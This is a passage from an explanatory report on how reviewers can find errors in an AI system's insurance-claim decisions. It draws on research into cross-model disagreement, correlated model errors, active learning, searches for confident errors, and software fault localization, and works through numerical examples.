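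The second model can also answer the question itself, which takes more computation. On school mathematics, checking whether the two answers matched had an AUROC of 0.898 for detecting errors, far above the 0.623 of cross-model perplexity. This result overstates how useful the check is, because in three of the 15 pairs the second model solved 90% of the problems and the first solved 37% or fewer. When two such models disagree, the first is nearly always wrong, and the obvious remedy is to use the second model's answers.

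### Asking several models, or asking only sometimes

An organisation that already draws ten samples from one model could draw two from each of five models instead. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. Choosing cases by disagreement within a group of models is an old idea in active learning, where it is called query by committee.

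The method scores how much two answers differ in meaning, from 0 (the same) to 1. It averages this score over pairs of answers from the first model, then over pairs with one answer from the first model and one from the group. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the part of the disagreement that resampling the first model can't reveal. If a model's own answers differ by 0.05 on average but differ from the group's by 0.45, the gap is 0.40, and the model may be confidently wrong.

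A model's average difference from the group was a better signal of error than ten samples from one model on all ten tasks. AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that need facts from several documents, and from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o on short factual questions. The gap between the first model and the group best separated right answers from wrong ones when the first model's own answers agreed, which is where resampling fails.

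With a small review budget, however, most of this improvement disappeared. Hamidieh and colleagues also measured accuracy on the questions left after the models declined the 10% with the highest scores. Using five models instead of one raised this accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, but lowered it slightly on four of the ten tasks. On German-to-English translation, AUROC rose by 0.13, but accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 96.2% to 96.0%.

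Disagreement is also misleading when a question has many good answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found it least useful on news summaries, where two models can write different summaries that are both good. They found it most useful on tasks with one right answer, where models that have learned the answer agree and those that haven't make different guesses.

Running a second model costs money, so *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses one only in doubtful cases. The method draws ten answers to each question from the first model. If they agree closely, it accepts the answer, and if they conflict widely, it treats the answer as wrong. The second model answers only the questions in between.

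They added a second model because methods that resample a single model had little room to improve. To estimate the best that any such method could do, they trained a neural network to predict errors from the agreement among one model's samples. Existing methods already did almost as well. Adding a second model, even one weaker than the first, raised this estimated limit. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset.

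With the two-stage rule, Xue and colleagues still had to consult Llama on 72% to 86.5% of the questions to keep 95% of the improvement. Hamidieh and colleagues object that such rules treat consistent answers as safe, and so skip the confident errors that a second model is best able to find. This objection is especially strong for a team that already reviews contradictions. Its reviewers may open the flagged files anyway, so it would do better to use the second model on decisions that raised no flag. In the invented system, those decisions contain 300 of the 500 errors.

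### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output most versions produce. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly.

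Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. Instead, two or more failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed at once on two of those.

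About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same parts. They didn't blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

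The number of failures a comparison could expose therefore depended heavily on which programs were compared. One program failed on 97 tests, and a program from the other university failed on 94 of the same tests. If their wrong outputs matched, comparing the two would have exposed only three of the first program's 97 failures. Comparing the first program with any of the six that never failed would have exposed all 97.

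*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents ran on models from several companies and wrote 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times, and 68% of possible trios had no failures.

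Language models also share errors when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

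Choosing a second model from a different company only partly avoids shared errors. Models from the same company did share more errors, but on the first leaderboard a model's accuracy made a bigger difference, and more accurate models had more wrong answers in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Shared errors also distort grading, because a model that judges another by its own answers will mark their shared mistakes as correct. In these data, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

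These percentages are higher than the share of errors a second model would miss, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 30% of the first model's errors and disagrees with the other 70%.

### Voting and flagging

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, well above the average model's 74.6% but below Gemini alone. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving them the legal sources, not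 from consensus.

Their conclusion is about voting, in which a wrong answer wins if enough models share it, but one dissenting model is enough to flag a question for review. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and all of them failed on only five. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found something similar with 37 models and more than 12,000 questions. At least 36 of the models gave the same wrong answer on only seven questions, and six of those had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option.

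With this many models, though, most questions get flagged. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions, all were wrong on five, and some were right and some were wrong on the other 205. If a law firm used Gemini's answers and had a lawyer check every question on which the 15 models disagreed, the lawyer would have to check at least 205 of the 305 questions, or 67%. Those 205 questions include 24 of Gemini's 29 errors, a capture rate of 83%. But the precision is only 12%, compared with an error rate of 9.5% across all of Gemini's answers. A random 205 questions would have contained about 19 or 20 of its errors. In the invented system, the same rate of disagreement would produce about 6,700 flags for 400 reviews.

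Each extra model adds flags because it makes errors of its own, and each of those errors causes a false alarm if the first model was right. Command R, the weakest of the 15 models, got 42% of the questions wrong, so it must have contradicted a correct answer from Gemini at least 100 times. The firm could instead flag only the questions on which the majority disagreed with Gemini. That would produce far fewer flags, but the majority made 48 errors and Gemini made 29, so when only one of them was right, it was more often Gemini.

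One good second model may be more useful than 14 mixed ones. Suppose the invented system makes yes-or-no decisions, and a second model decides the same 10,000 claims and also makes 500 errors. The models disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. Because they make the same number of errors, each also has the same number of errors that the other doesn't share. Half of the disagreements will therefore be errors by the first model, however many errors the two share. The table shows what happens if staff review 400 disagreements chosen at random. If there are fewer than 400, staff review them all and fill the remaining places with randomly chosen claims.

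| Errors by the second model | Errors shared with the first | Disagreements | First model's errors among them | Errors caught by 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 700 | 350 | 200 |
| 500 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,100 | 300 | 109 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 300 | 57 |

Reviewing contradictions caught about 100 errors. Reviewing disagreements with an equally accurate second model would catch twice as many, even if that model repeated 60% of the first model's mistakes. Using a second model that made twice as many errors as the first would catch hardly more than reviewing contradictions, and using one that made four times as many would catch fewer. If the two models are equally accurate, shared errors reduce the number caught only when they leave fewer disagreements than staff have time to review. If the second model makes more errors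 than the first, shared errors always reduce the number caught, because they lower the proportion of disagreements in which the first model is wrong. For example, if the second model made 1,000 errors, raising the number shared with the first from 200 to 400 would cut the errors caught from 109 to 57.

If the second model is clearly better than the first, the insurer should use the second model's decisions. Suppose the second model makes 250 errors, 150 of which the first also makes. The models disagree on 450 claims, and reviewing 400 of these leaves 189 errors if the insurer keeps the first model's decisions, but 161 if it uses the second's. Adding a second model to check the first is therefore most useful when the two are about equally good, and it roughly doubles the cost of running the system.

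### What disagreement proves without an answer key

We can learn something about two models' accuracy from how often they disagree, even without knowing the right answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who give different answers to a question with one right answer can't both be right. If they agree on everything, however, their agreement doesn't show whether they are right, because both could be entirely right or entirely wrong.

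For yes-or-no decisions, exactly one of the two models is wrong each time they disagree. This sets a minimum for their combined errors:

errors of the first + errors of the second ≥ number of disagreements

If the insurer's two models disagree on 700 claims, at least one of them has made 350 errors or more. An insurer that had promised an error rate below 3% for both models would know, before anyone reviewed a file, that at least one had missed that target.

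Corrada-Emmanuel shows that the number of times each judge gave each answer can rule out some levels of accuracy, even without a record of who answered what on which question. In his example, two judges each compare 25 pairs of AI responses and say whether the first is better, the second is better or they tie. One judge, a panel of researchers, chose the first response 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other, GPT-4, chose the first 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. A judge can't correctly identify more ties than it declares, and the same holds for the other two answers. The smaller of the two judges' totals for each answer are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17, or 68% of the 25 pairs. The two judges therefore can't both have correctly identified more than 68% of the true cases of each answer.

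Corrada-Emmanuel gives a stricter limit of 46%, but this appears to be a mistake. Both judges could have produced these totals while being at least 67% accurate on every kind of case, if the first response was better in 6 pairs, the second was better in 15, and 4 were ties.

A test like this can signal a problem, but it doesn't identify the weak judge or the wrong decisions, so staff can't use it to choose which files to open. It also assumes that each question has a right answer. Human experts who judged AI responses for the same dataset agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. When a claim depends on a similar matter of judgment, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, two models may disagree even though neither has made an error that a reviewer could correct.

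## What has active learning shown about choosing cases by doubt?

Researchers in active learning have long used uncertainty, disagreement between models and inconsistency to choose which examples people should label. They test a method by training one model on the cases the method selects and another on the same number of random cases, then comparing their accuracy. A reviewer needs a slightly different test, because a wrong decision can be worth correcting even if a model would learn nothing from it. Some of the best-known failures in active learning therefore look quite different to a reviewer.

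### Three ways to choose by doubt

The usual active learning procedure starts with a few labeled examples and a large pool of unlabeled ones (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023, *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*).

1. Pick an example from the pool with a selection rule.
2. Ask a person for the correct label.
3. Move the example to the labeled set.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat until the labeling budget runs out.

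Active learning methods differ mainly in how they select examples. Uncertainty sampling picks the example with the model's least certain prediction. One common version, margin sampling, picks the example with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, trains several models on the labeled examples and picks the example they disagree on most.

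Inconsistency-based selection needs only one model. It alters each example in ways that shouldn't change the answer, such as mirroring a photograph, and picks the example on which the model's predictions vary most. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency-based Semi-supervised Active Learning*, measure this by taking the variance of each possible answer's probability and adding the variances up:

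inconsistency = Σ Var(p₀, p₁, …, p_N)

Here p₀ is an answer's probability for the original example, p₁ to p_N are its probabilities for the altered copies, and the sum runs over the possible answers.

The three rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an insurer can have only one of three claims labeled. The table gives the probability that each claim is valid.

| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
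|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two other models on the committee | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.88, 0.93 |
| The model, on two reworded copies | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.60 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A, because 0.52 is closest to an even chance. Query by committee picks B, the only claim the models disagree on. Inconsistency-based selection picks C, because it scores 0.10 and the others score less than 0.001, even though the model was most confident about C.

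### Where doubt beat random choice

Lu and colleagues compared 17 selection methods on 26 tabular datasets with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as heart disease and spam. Each run started with 20 labeled examples and continued until the whole pool had labels, and the score was the average accuracy along the way. Uncertainty sampling had the best score on 18 of the datasets. On those, it beat random choice by at most three percentage points, partly because the average includes the end of the run, when every method has labeled nearly everything. Ten of the 17 methods, including some very elaborate ones, did not significantly outperform random choice.

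Tests published in November 2026 had similar results. On tabular data, *probly* (2026) reports that no method beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most didn't even beat the same model with random sampling.

The choice of model used to measure doubt also matters. An earlier benchmark had ranked uncertainty sampling lower, and Lu and colleagues traced this to using one type of model to pick the examples and another to learn from them. Using the same type for both gave better results on 22 datasets. On one dataset, the mismatch cut average accuracy to 80.5%, compared with 89.3% for random choice. An insurer that ranks its decisions by the uncertainty of a cheap stand-in model may have the same problem, since the stand-in can be uncertain about different claims from the ones the main system gets wrong.

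Gao and colleagues tested inconsistency on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of test images the model classified correctly.

| Labeled images | Random | Uncertainty (entropy) | Variety | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| 1,000 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| 4,000 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |

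Choosing images by inconsistency worked better with 2,000 labels than choosing at random did with 4,000. But this depended on also training the model on the unlabeled images, by rewarding it for giving the same prediction to an image and its altered copies. If the predictions for an image still varied, that training had failed on it, and a human label was especially useful. When the researchers trained on 3,000 labeled images alone, inconsistency scored 82.75%, practically tied with entropy at 82.67%, while random choice scored 80.81%.

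Another result from the same study matters more to a reviewer. Among the 1% of images that each method ranked highest, inconsistency found more high-confidence errors than entropy did. These classifiers are far simpler than current systems, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Still, the result supports the idea behind claim C, that altering an input can expose an error even when the model seems sure.

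A more recent experiment appears to favor inconsistency too, but its details are less encouraging. Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp (2025), in *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection*, worked with laser scans of streets, in which a model draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They mirrored each scan from left to right and compared the number of boxes in the original (n₀) with the number in the mirrored copy (n₁):

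score = |n₀ − n₁| / max(n₀, n₁)

The score is the difference between the number of objects the model finds in a scan and the number it finds in the scan's mirror image, divided by the larger number. Counts of two and four give a score of 0.5, while counts of 20 and 22 give 0.09. Selecting scans by this score took half as many labeled scans to match the performance of random selection.

However, Rivera and colleagues got this result by starting with the lowest scores above zero. When they started with the most inconsistent scans, the model did worse than with random selection when 20% to 40% of the data was labeled. Crowded streets tend to get low scores, as in the example with 20 and 22 boxes, and the researchers conclude that the score was acting as a proxy for the number of objects. A crowded scan gives the model more to learn from per label. The overall gain was also only one or two percentage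 points, and the researchers plotted the best of three runs. The result is weak evidence that a model needs the most help where it contradicts itself.

### Hard cases that teach nothing

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models on four sets of questions about photographs. The methods included uncertainty sampling, disagreement between versions of a model, and selection for variety. None reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

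To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples in such datasets, this probability stayed low throughout. These examples came in groups, which the paper calls collective outliers. Some questions required the model to read text ("What is the first word on the black car?"), some required outside knowledge ("What does the symbol on the blanket mean?") and some had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?"). The models were unsure about all of them, so the selection methods picked them early and used labels on examples the models couldn't learn.

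When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. This supports their explanation, but developers can't use it as a remedy because finding the outliers this way requires labels for the entire pool.

The same selections might have been very useful to a reviewer. A model that can't read will usually get a question about the words on a car wrong, and a person can correct the answer in seconds. So choosing by doubt could still be better than random choice for finding errors, even though it was no better for training. It may have failed to help training more because it found so many cases that the model couldn't handle. Questions like the one about the shelf are an exception, because the model may have given a reasonable answer, leaving the reviewer nothing to correct.

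Current models can read text in photographs, so some of these outliers are no longer a problem. But every system will have some cases that more training can't fix. If a claim depends on a document that is missing from the file, labeling a thousand similar claims won't teach the system what the document says, but a reviewer can phone the customer and ask for the document.

With modern language models, selection can also fail because the models already know so much. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters on judgments about which of two answers was better. Their selection method took the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that it rated most differently. This gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did make training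 more stable for one older model, Gemma 2B. Under two of the automated judges, its scores on general tests fell by 10 to 12 points on average with random pairs but hardly changed with selected pairs. The researchers tried only one selection method, and they too measured how much the models improved, not how many errors the method found.

### Near-duplicates

Retraining after every label is slow, so people usually label examples in batches. If a rule scores each example separately, near-identical examples get near-identical scores, so they enter the batch together and waste labels. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the images with the highest entropy were clustered together, while the most inconsistent ones were about as varied as a random selection.

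One remedy is to select for variety. The method in the "Variety" column above, called k-center, repeatedly picks the example that is farthest from its nearest labeled neighbor. But in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, three methods that selected only for variety usually failed to beat random choice by a significant margin. A hybrid that looked for typical examples among the doubtful ones did much better, and often ranked just behind uncertainty sampling. Lu and colleagues picked one example at a time. Once the model has learned from one of a group of duplicates, it is usually less unsure about the others, so duplicates were unlikely to do much harm in their benchmark.

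An insurer that reviews claims to protect its customers should mostly concentrate its reviews where it finds errors, rather than spread them out. If the first few reviews in a group of similar claims turn up errors, the rest of the group should move up the queue, and if they turn up none, the rest can move down.

### Unfamiliar cases

A model's uncertainty depends on what it has learned, so it can be least reliable where the model has learned least. This is a problem early in active learning. Gao and colleagues compared a model that began selecting images after 50 random labels with one that began after 100. When both had 150 labels, the model that began earlier was less accurate. With so few examples, it had misplaced the boundaries between classes, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to which images to label.

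A system that has been in use for years can have the same trouble with a new kind of case. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of chemical compounds, using data with no fluorine compounds. They then had the models select which fluorine compounds to learn from, and repeated the experiment with iron.

Fluorine was a much harder test than iron. A neural network's average error in predicting the energy of formation was about 30 times as large for fluorine compounds as for familiar ones, but less than twice as large for iron compounds. Dale and colleagues also built committees from two common types of model based on decision trees and had them pick the compounds on which their members disagreed most. For energy of formation, random choice did as well as the committees or better with both elements. The committees beat random choice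 on only one task, predicting the band gap (an electrical property) of iron compounds, and only after a fifth of the pool had been added to the training data.

The researchers also adjusted the uncertainty estimates to match the models' errors on familiar compounds, and this generally didn't help.

Every compound in these pools contained the new element, so the experiment tested only whether doubt could rank unfamiliar cases against one another. Doubt might still separate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones, and the neural networks were more uncertain about fluorine compounds as a group. If an insurer starts to cover home batteries, its system may well show more doubt about battery claims than about others, which is a good reason to review some of them. But until the system has learned about batteries, staff may do just as well to pick those claims at random as to start with the most doubtful.

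### Looking for confident errors

Choosing cases by doubt assumes that the model shows some doubt. Uncertainty sampling steers people away from errors that a model makes with high confidence, which are often called unknown unknowns. Researchers have tried two other ways to find these errors: relying on human ingenuity and searching systematically.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, made a game of finding classifier errors. They paid people online to find web pages that either of two classifiers got wrong, one that detected hate speech and one that detected adult content. Random checks are impractical for this. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each kind of page, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed.

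The rules of the game took several attempts to get right. At first, players had to wait for a human verdict on each page, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, players mostly sent in harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, which were easier to find. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid up to 50 cents for each error, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident.

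The researchers compared the game with a standard check, in which people inspected equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages from the game and 9% of those from the standard check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

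These errors also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of the game's pages could classify the rest of them well, but it did poorly on the errors from the standard check. The two methods had evidently found different kinds of mistake. Because players go looking for failures, the game doesn't measure how often a classifier fails in normal use. (Carefully selected cases can help with that too: *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of error rates that were typically 32% closer to the truth than estimates from random testing.)

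Later projects developed the idea. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) gives players a simple rule that approximates when a model is confident and challenges them to find exceptions. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest to find photographs that image classifiers got wrong.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search, leaving people only to check the cases it selected. Their example is a model that has seen only black dogs and only white or brown cats. It learns to go by color, so it confidently calls a white dog a cat. Errors like this come in groups, and the method has two steps to find them:

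1. Take the decisions in which the model's confidence was above 65%, and divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. Check one decision from each group. After that, keep choosing the group with the highest value of (share of errors found so far) + √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group.

The square root is large for groups that people have hardly checked, so the search doesn't settle too early on the first group with errors. Suppose staff have made 30 checks. They found four errors in ten checks of group A, one in 18 checks of group B, and none in two checks of group C. The values are 1.22 for A, 0.67 for B and 1.84 for C, so the next check goes to C. (The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out.)

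In tests on photographs and short texts, this search found confident errors more efficiently than choosing at random or starting with the least confident decisions. But in three of the four tests, the researchers had created the errors by removing whole groups of examples from the training data. This guaranteed grouped errors, which the method assumes.

Bansal and Weld (2018) point out in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that the search keeps finding errors caused by the same weakness. In their test on photographs, most of the first five errors found by an ideal version of the search were on pictures of tabby cats near a cage. They propose rewarding errors that differ from the ones already found. That is more useful to a developer who wants to know all of a system's weaknesses than to a reviewer who wants to correct as many decisions as possible.

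Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many of these errors were never surprising. A well-calibrated model that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that the model's own confidence would predict:

ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

On two of four datasets, starting with the least confident decisions did about as well by this measure as any of the three more sophisticated searches. On photographs of cats and dogs, this approach did as well as Lakkaraju and colleagues' method. Maurer and Bennette's method scored 1.6 times as high as either.

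A high ratio of actual to expected errors shows where a model is overconfident, but it isn't what a reviewer should aim for. If staff check 100 decisions made at 95% confidence and find 15 errors instead of the expected 5, the ratio is 3. If they check 100 made at 65% confidence and find the expected 35 errors, the ratio is only 1, but they correct 20 more decisions.

Confident errors are still worth looking for when enough of them share a cause. In the invented system, contradiction checks miss 300 errors among 9,200 unflagged decisions. Suppose 60 of these errors are burst-pipe claims that the system refused because it misclassified them as floods, and that they are among 200 unflagged refusals for water damage. Reviewing all 200 refusals would catch 60 errors, while reviewing 200 flagged decisions, 25% of which are wrong, would catch about 50.

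That group is hard to find. If staff divided the unflagged decisions into 46 groups of 200 and checked one from each, they would use 46 reviews and have only a 30% chance of finding a burst-pipe error. Lakkaraju and colleagues let their method check a fifth of all the confident decisions, which here would be 1,840 reviews, more than four times the monthly review budget. The approach from *Beat the Machine* would take much less work. A claims handler who suspects that the system confuses burst pipes with floods can write a few test claims and see whether it refuses them. If it does, the staff know which 200 files to open, and the developers know what to fix before next month.

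## What has software debugging shown about following contradictions to faults?

When a program fails a test, its programmers know that it contains a fault, but not which of its thousands of lines to correct. An insurer whose system contradicts itself is in much the same position. Software researchers have built tools that use contradictions to narrow the search, and have run experiments to test whether the tools help their users.

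### Contradictions in what programmers believed

A bug-finding tool needs to know the rules a program should obey, but in large systems nobody has written most of them down. Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, inferred the rules from the code. Each line implies that its programmer believed something. If two lines imply opposite beliefs, at least one is wrong, and a tool can report the conflict without knowing which.

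Engler and colleagues call a belief a MUST belief if the code leaves no doubt about it. For example, code that reads data through a pointer, a variable that holds the data's location, implies a belief that the pointer isn't null. A null pointer points to nothing, and a program that tries to read through one will usually crash. One driver in Linux, the open-source operating system, would have crashed the system because, when its check found that a pointer was null, it printed an error message containing data that it read through the same pointer.

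A MAY belief is one that the code suggests but that could be a coincidence. If a programmer calls one function and then another, the two may belong together, like locking and unlocking shared data, or they may just happen to be neighbors. The tool treats every such pattern as a rule, counts how often the code follows it, and ranks the exceptions by a z-score:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it, which the researchers usually set at 0.9. If 99 places out of 100 follow the rule, z is 3 and the one exception is probably a bug. If three out of four do, z is −1 and the exception goes far down the list.

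The table shows what the researchers found in Linux and OpenBSD, another open-source operating system.

| What the check looked for | Type of belief | Bugs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or pointless checks for null pointers | MUST | 205 | 40 | 84% |
| Unsafe use of pointers supplied by users | MUST | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Failure to check whether a function had failed | MAY | 195 | 37 | 84% |
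| Use of memory after its release | MAY | 23 | 11 | 68% |
| Missing second half of a pair, such as an unlock | MAY | 23 | 11 | 68% |

The researchers started with the most credible reports and stopped when false alarms became too frequent, so precision across all the reports would have been somewhat lower than these figures. They also didn't know how many bugs the code contained, so they couldn't calculate a capture rate. But they sent almost all the bugs they found to the systems' developers, who fixed many of them.

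The researchers first picked a threshold and accepted every rule above it. A low threshold gave them too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. They solved the problem by ranking the individual reports and working down from the top, which would also suit a team with a fixed review budget.

One of the worst bugs was found through a false alarm. The tool flagged code that used a function's result without checking whether it was null. That code was correct, because when this function fails it returns a disguised error code, never null. The tool had inferred the need for a null check from a different piece of code, which did check for null and so would have missed the failure and corrupted the computer's memory. The two pieces of code did contradict each other, but the tool had flagged the correct one, so a programmer who looked only there would have dismissed the report.

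An insurer could infer rules from its system's decisions in the same way. If the system refused 99 of 100 claims that arrived more than a year after the damage, the one it paid would be worth checking. But the method relies on the majority being right. Engler and colleagues assume that programmers are usually right, and they studied code written by hundreds or thousands of developers. An AI system's decisions all come from one source, so most of them can easily follow the same mistaken rule. If the invented system wrongly refused 60 burst-pipe claims and rightly paid one, z would be 2.2, and the method would flag the only correct decision of the 61 for review.

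### Bugs that no rule covers

People still have to supply the general form of each rule, such as "A must be followed by B", and a bug that fits none of these forms raises no contradiction. In *From Uncertainty to Belief*, Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006) say they believe, from their experience building such tools, that a great many bugs survive in code the tools have already checked. In their view, the tools were mostly capable of finding these bugs but lacked the rules. Their own method inferred which functions acquire and release resources such as memory. Its inferences were right 80% to 90% of the time across five programs, and it exposed missing and incorrect entries in a commercial tool's rules.

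They also point out that people notice a defect in a checking tool when it causes false alarms, but if the defect makes the tool miss bugs, they learn of it only by rerunning the tool on old cases and comparing the results. A consistency check that missed contradictions would be just as hard to notice, because an insurer could take the absence of flags to mean there were no contradictions. Staff can guard against this by regularly giving the check a contradiction they know it should flag.

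*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) describes turning a research tool into a commercial product and offers the law "No Check = No Bug", meaning that a tool finds no bugs in code it doesn't check. Much of the difficulty was mundane. The company's tool couldn't check files it couldn't find or read, and customers' code was full of constructions that their own software accepted but the tool didn't. An insurer may likewise find that its checks skip scanned letters or claims in an unusual format, and it should count those decisions as unchecked, not as consistent.

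### From a failed test to a faulty line

The tools described so far read a program's code without running it. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, runs the program and looks for contradictions in its outputs. It is the software version of the consistency checks described earlier. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so a program that gives 0.643 for the sine of 40 degrees and 0.629 for the sine of 140 degrees has a bug.

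A failed test of this kind doesn't show which line is at fault. Fault localization ranks the parts of a program by how likely they are to contain the cause of a failure. The most studied version, called spectrum-based, uses a record of which tests ran which statements. A statement is suspicious if failing tests often run it and passing tests rarely do. One of the best-known formulas is Ochiai, which Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, write as follows:

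suspicion = failed(s) / √(total failed × (failed(s) + passed(s)))

Here failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run statement s, and "total failed" is the number of failing tests overall. The score is 1 for a statement that every failing test runs and no passing test runs, and 0 for a statement that no failing test runs.

### Ranking contradictory decisions

Reviewers can use the same formula to help choose which of several contradictory AI decisions to review first. They treat each decision as a program statement and each consistency check as a test that runs the decisions it compares.

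Suppose five customers with the same policy claim for the same kind of damage, and their evidence gets stronger from A to E. If the system pays one of these claims, it should also pay every claim with stronger evidence. The system refuses A, pays B and C, refuses D and pays E. Staff check all ten pairs, and two fail because the system paid B and C but refused D, which had stronger evidence than either.

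| Decision | Failed checks | Passed checks | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refused | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B, paid | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| C, paid | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| D, refused | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| E, paid | 0 | 4 | 0 |

D comes first because a single mistake there would explain both failures. If the refusal was wrong, correcting it removes both contradictions. If it was right, the review still exposes two errors, because the system should not have paid B or C.

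Every decision in this example takes part in four checks, so Ochiai ranks the decisions by how many checks they fail. Its ranking can differ from a count of failures only when some decisions take part in more checks than others. For instance, it ranks a decision that fails two out of two checks above one that fails three out of twelve.

### What the ranking misses

A test can run a faulty statement and still get the right result, which software engineers call coincidental correctness. Suppose a program should charge a late fee when a payment is more than 30 days overdue, but a programmer has written "30 days or more". The program is wrong only for payments exactly 30 days overdue. If one failing test and 24 passing tests run this statement, its score is 1/√25 = 0.2. A harmless statement run by the failing test and only three passing tests scores 1/√4 = 0.5, so it ranks above the faulty one.

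Consistency checks have the same weakness. Refusing the claim with the weakest evidence cannot break the insurer's rule, so decision A scores 0 whether or not the refusal was right. If the system wrongly refused all five claims, all ten checks would still pass.

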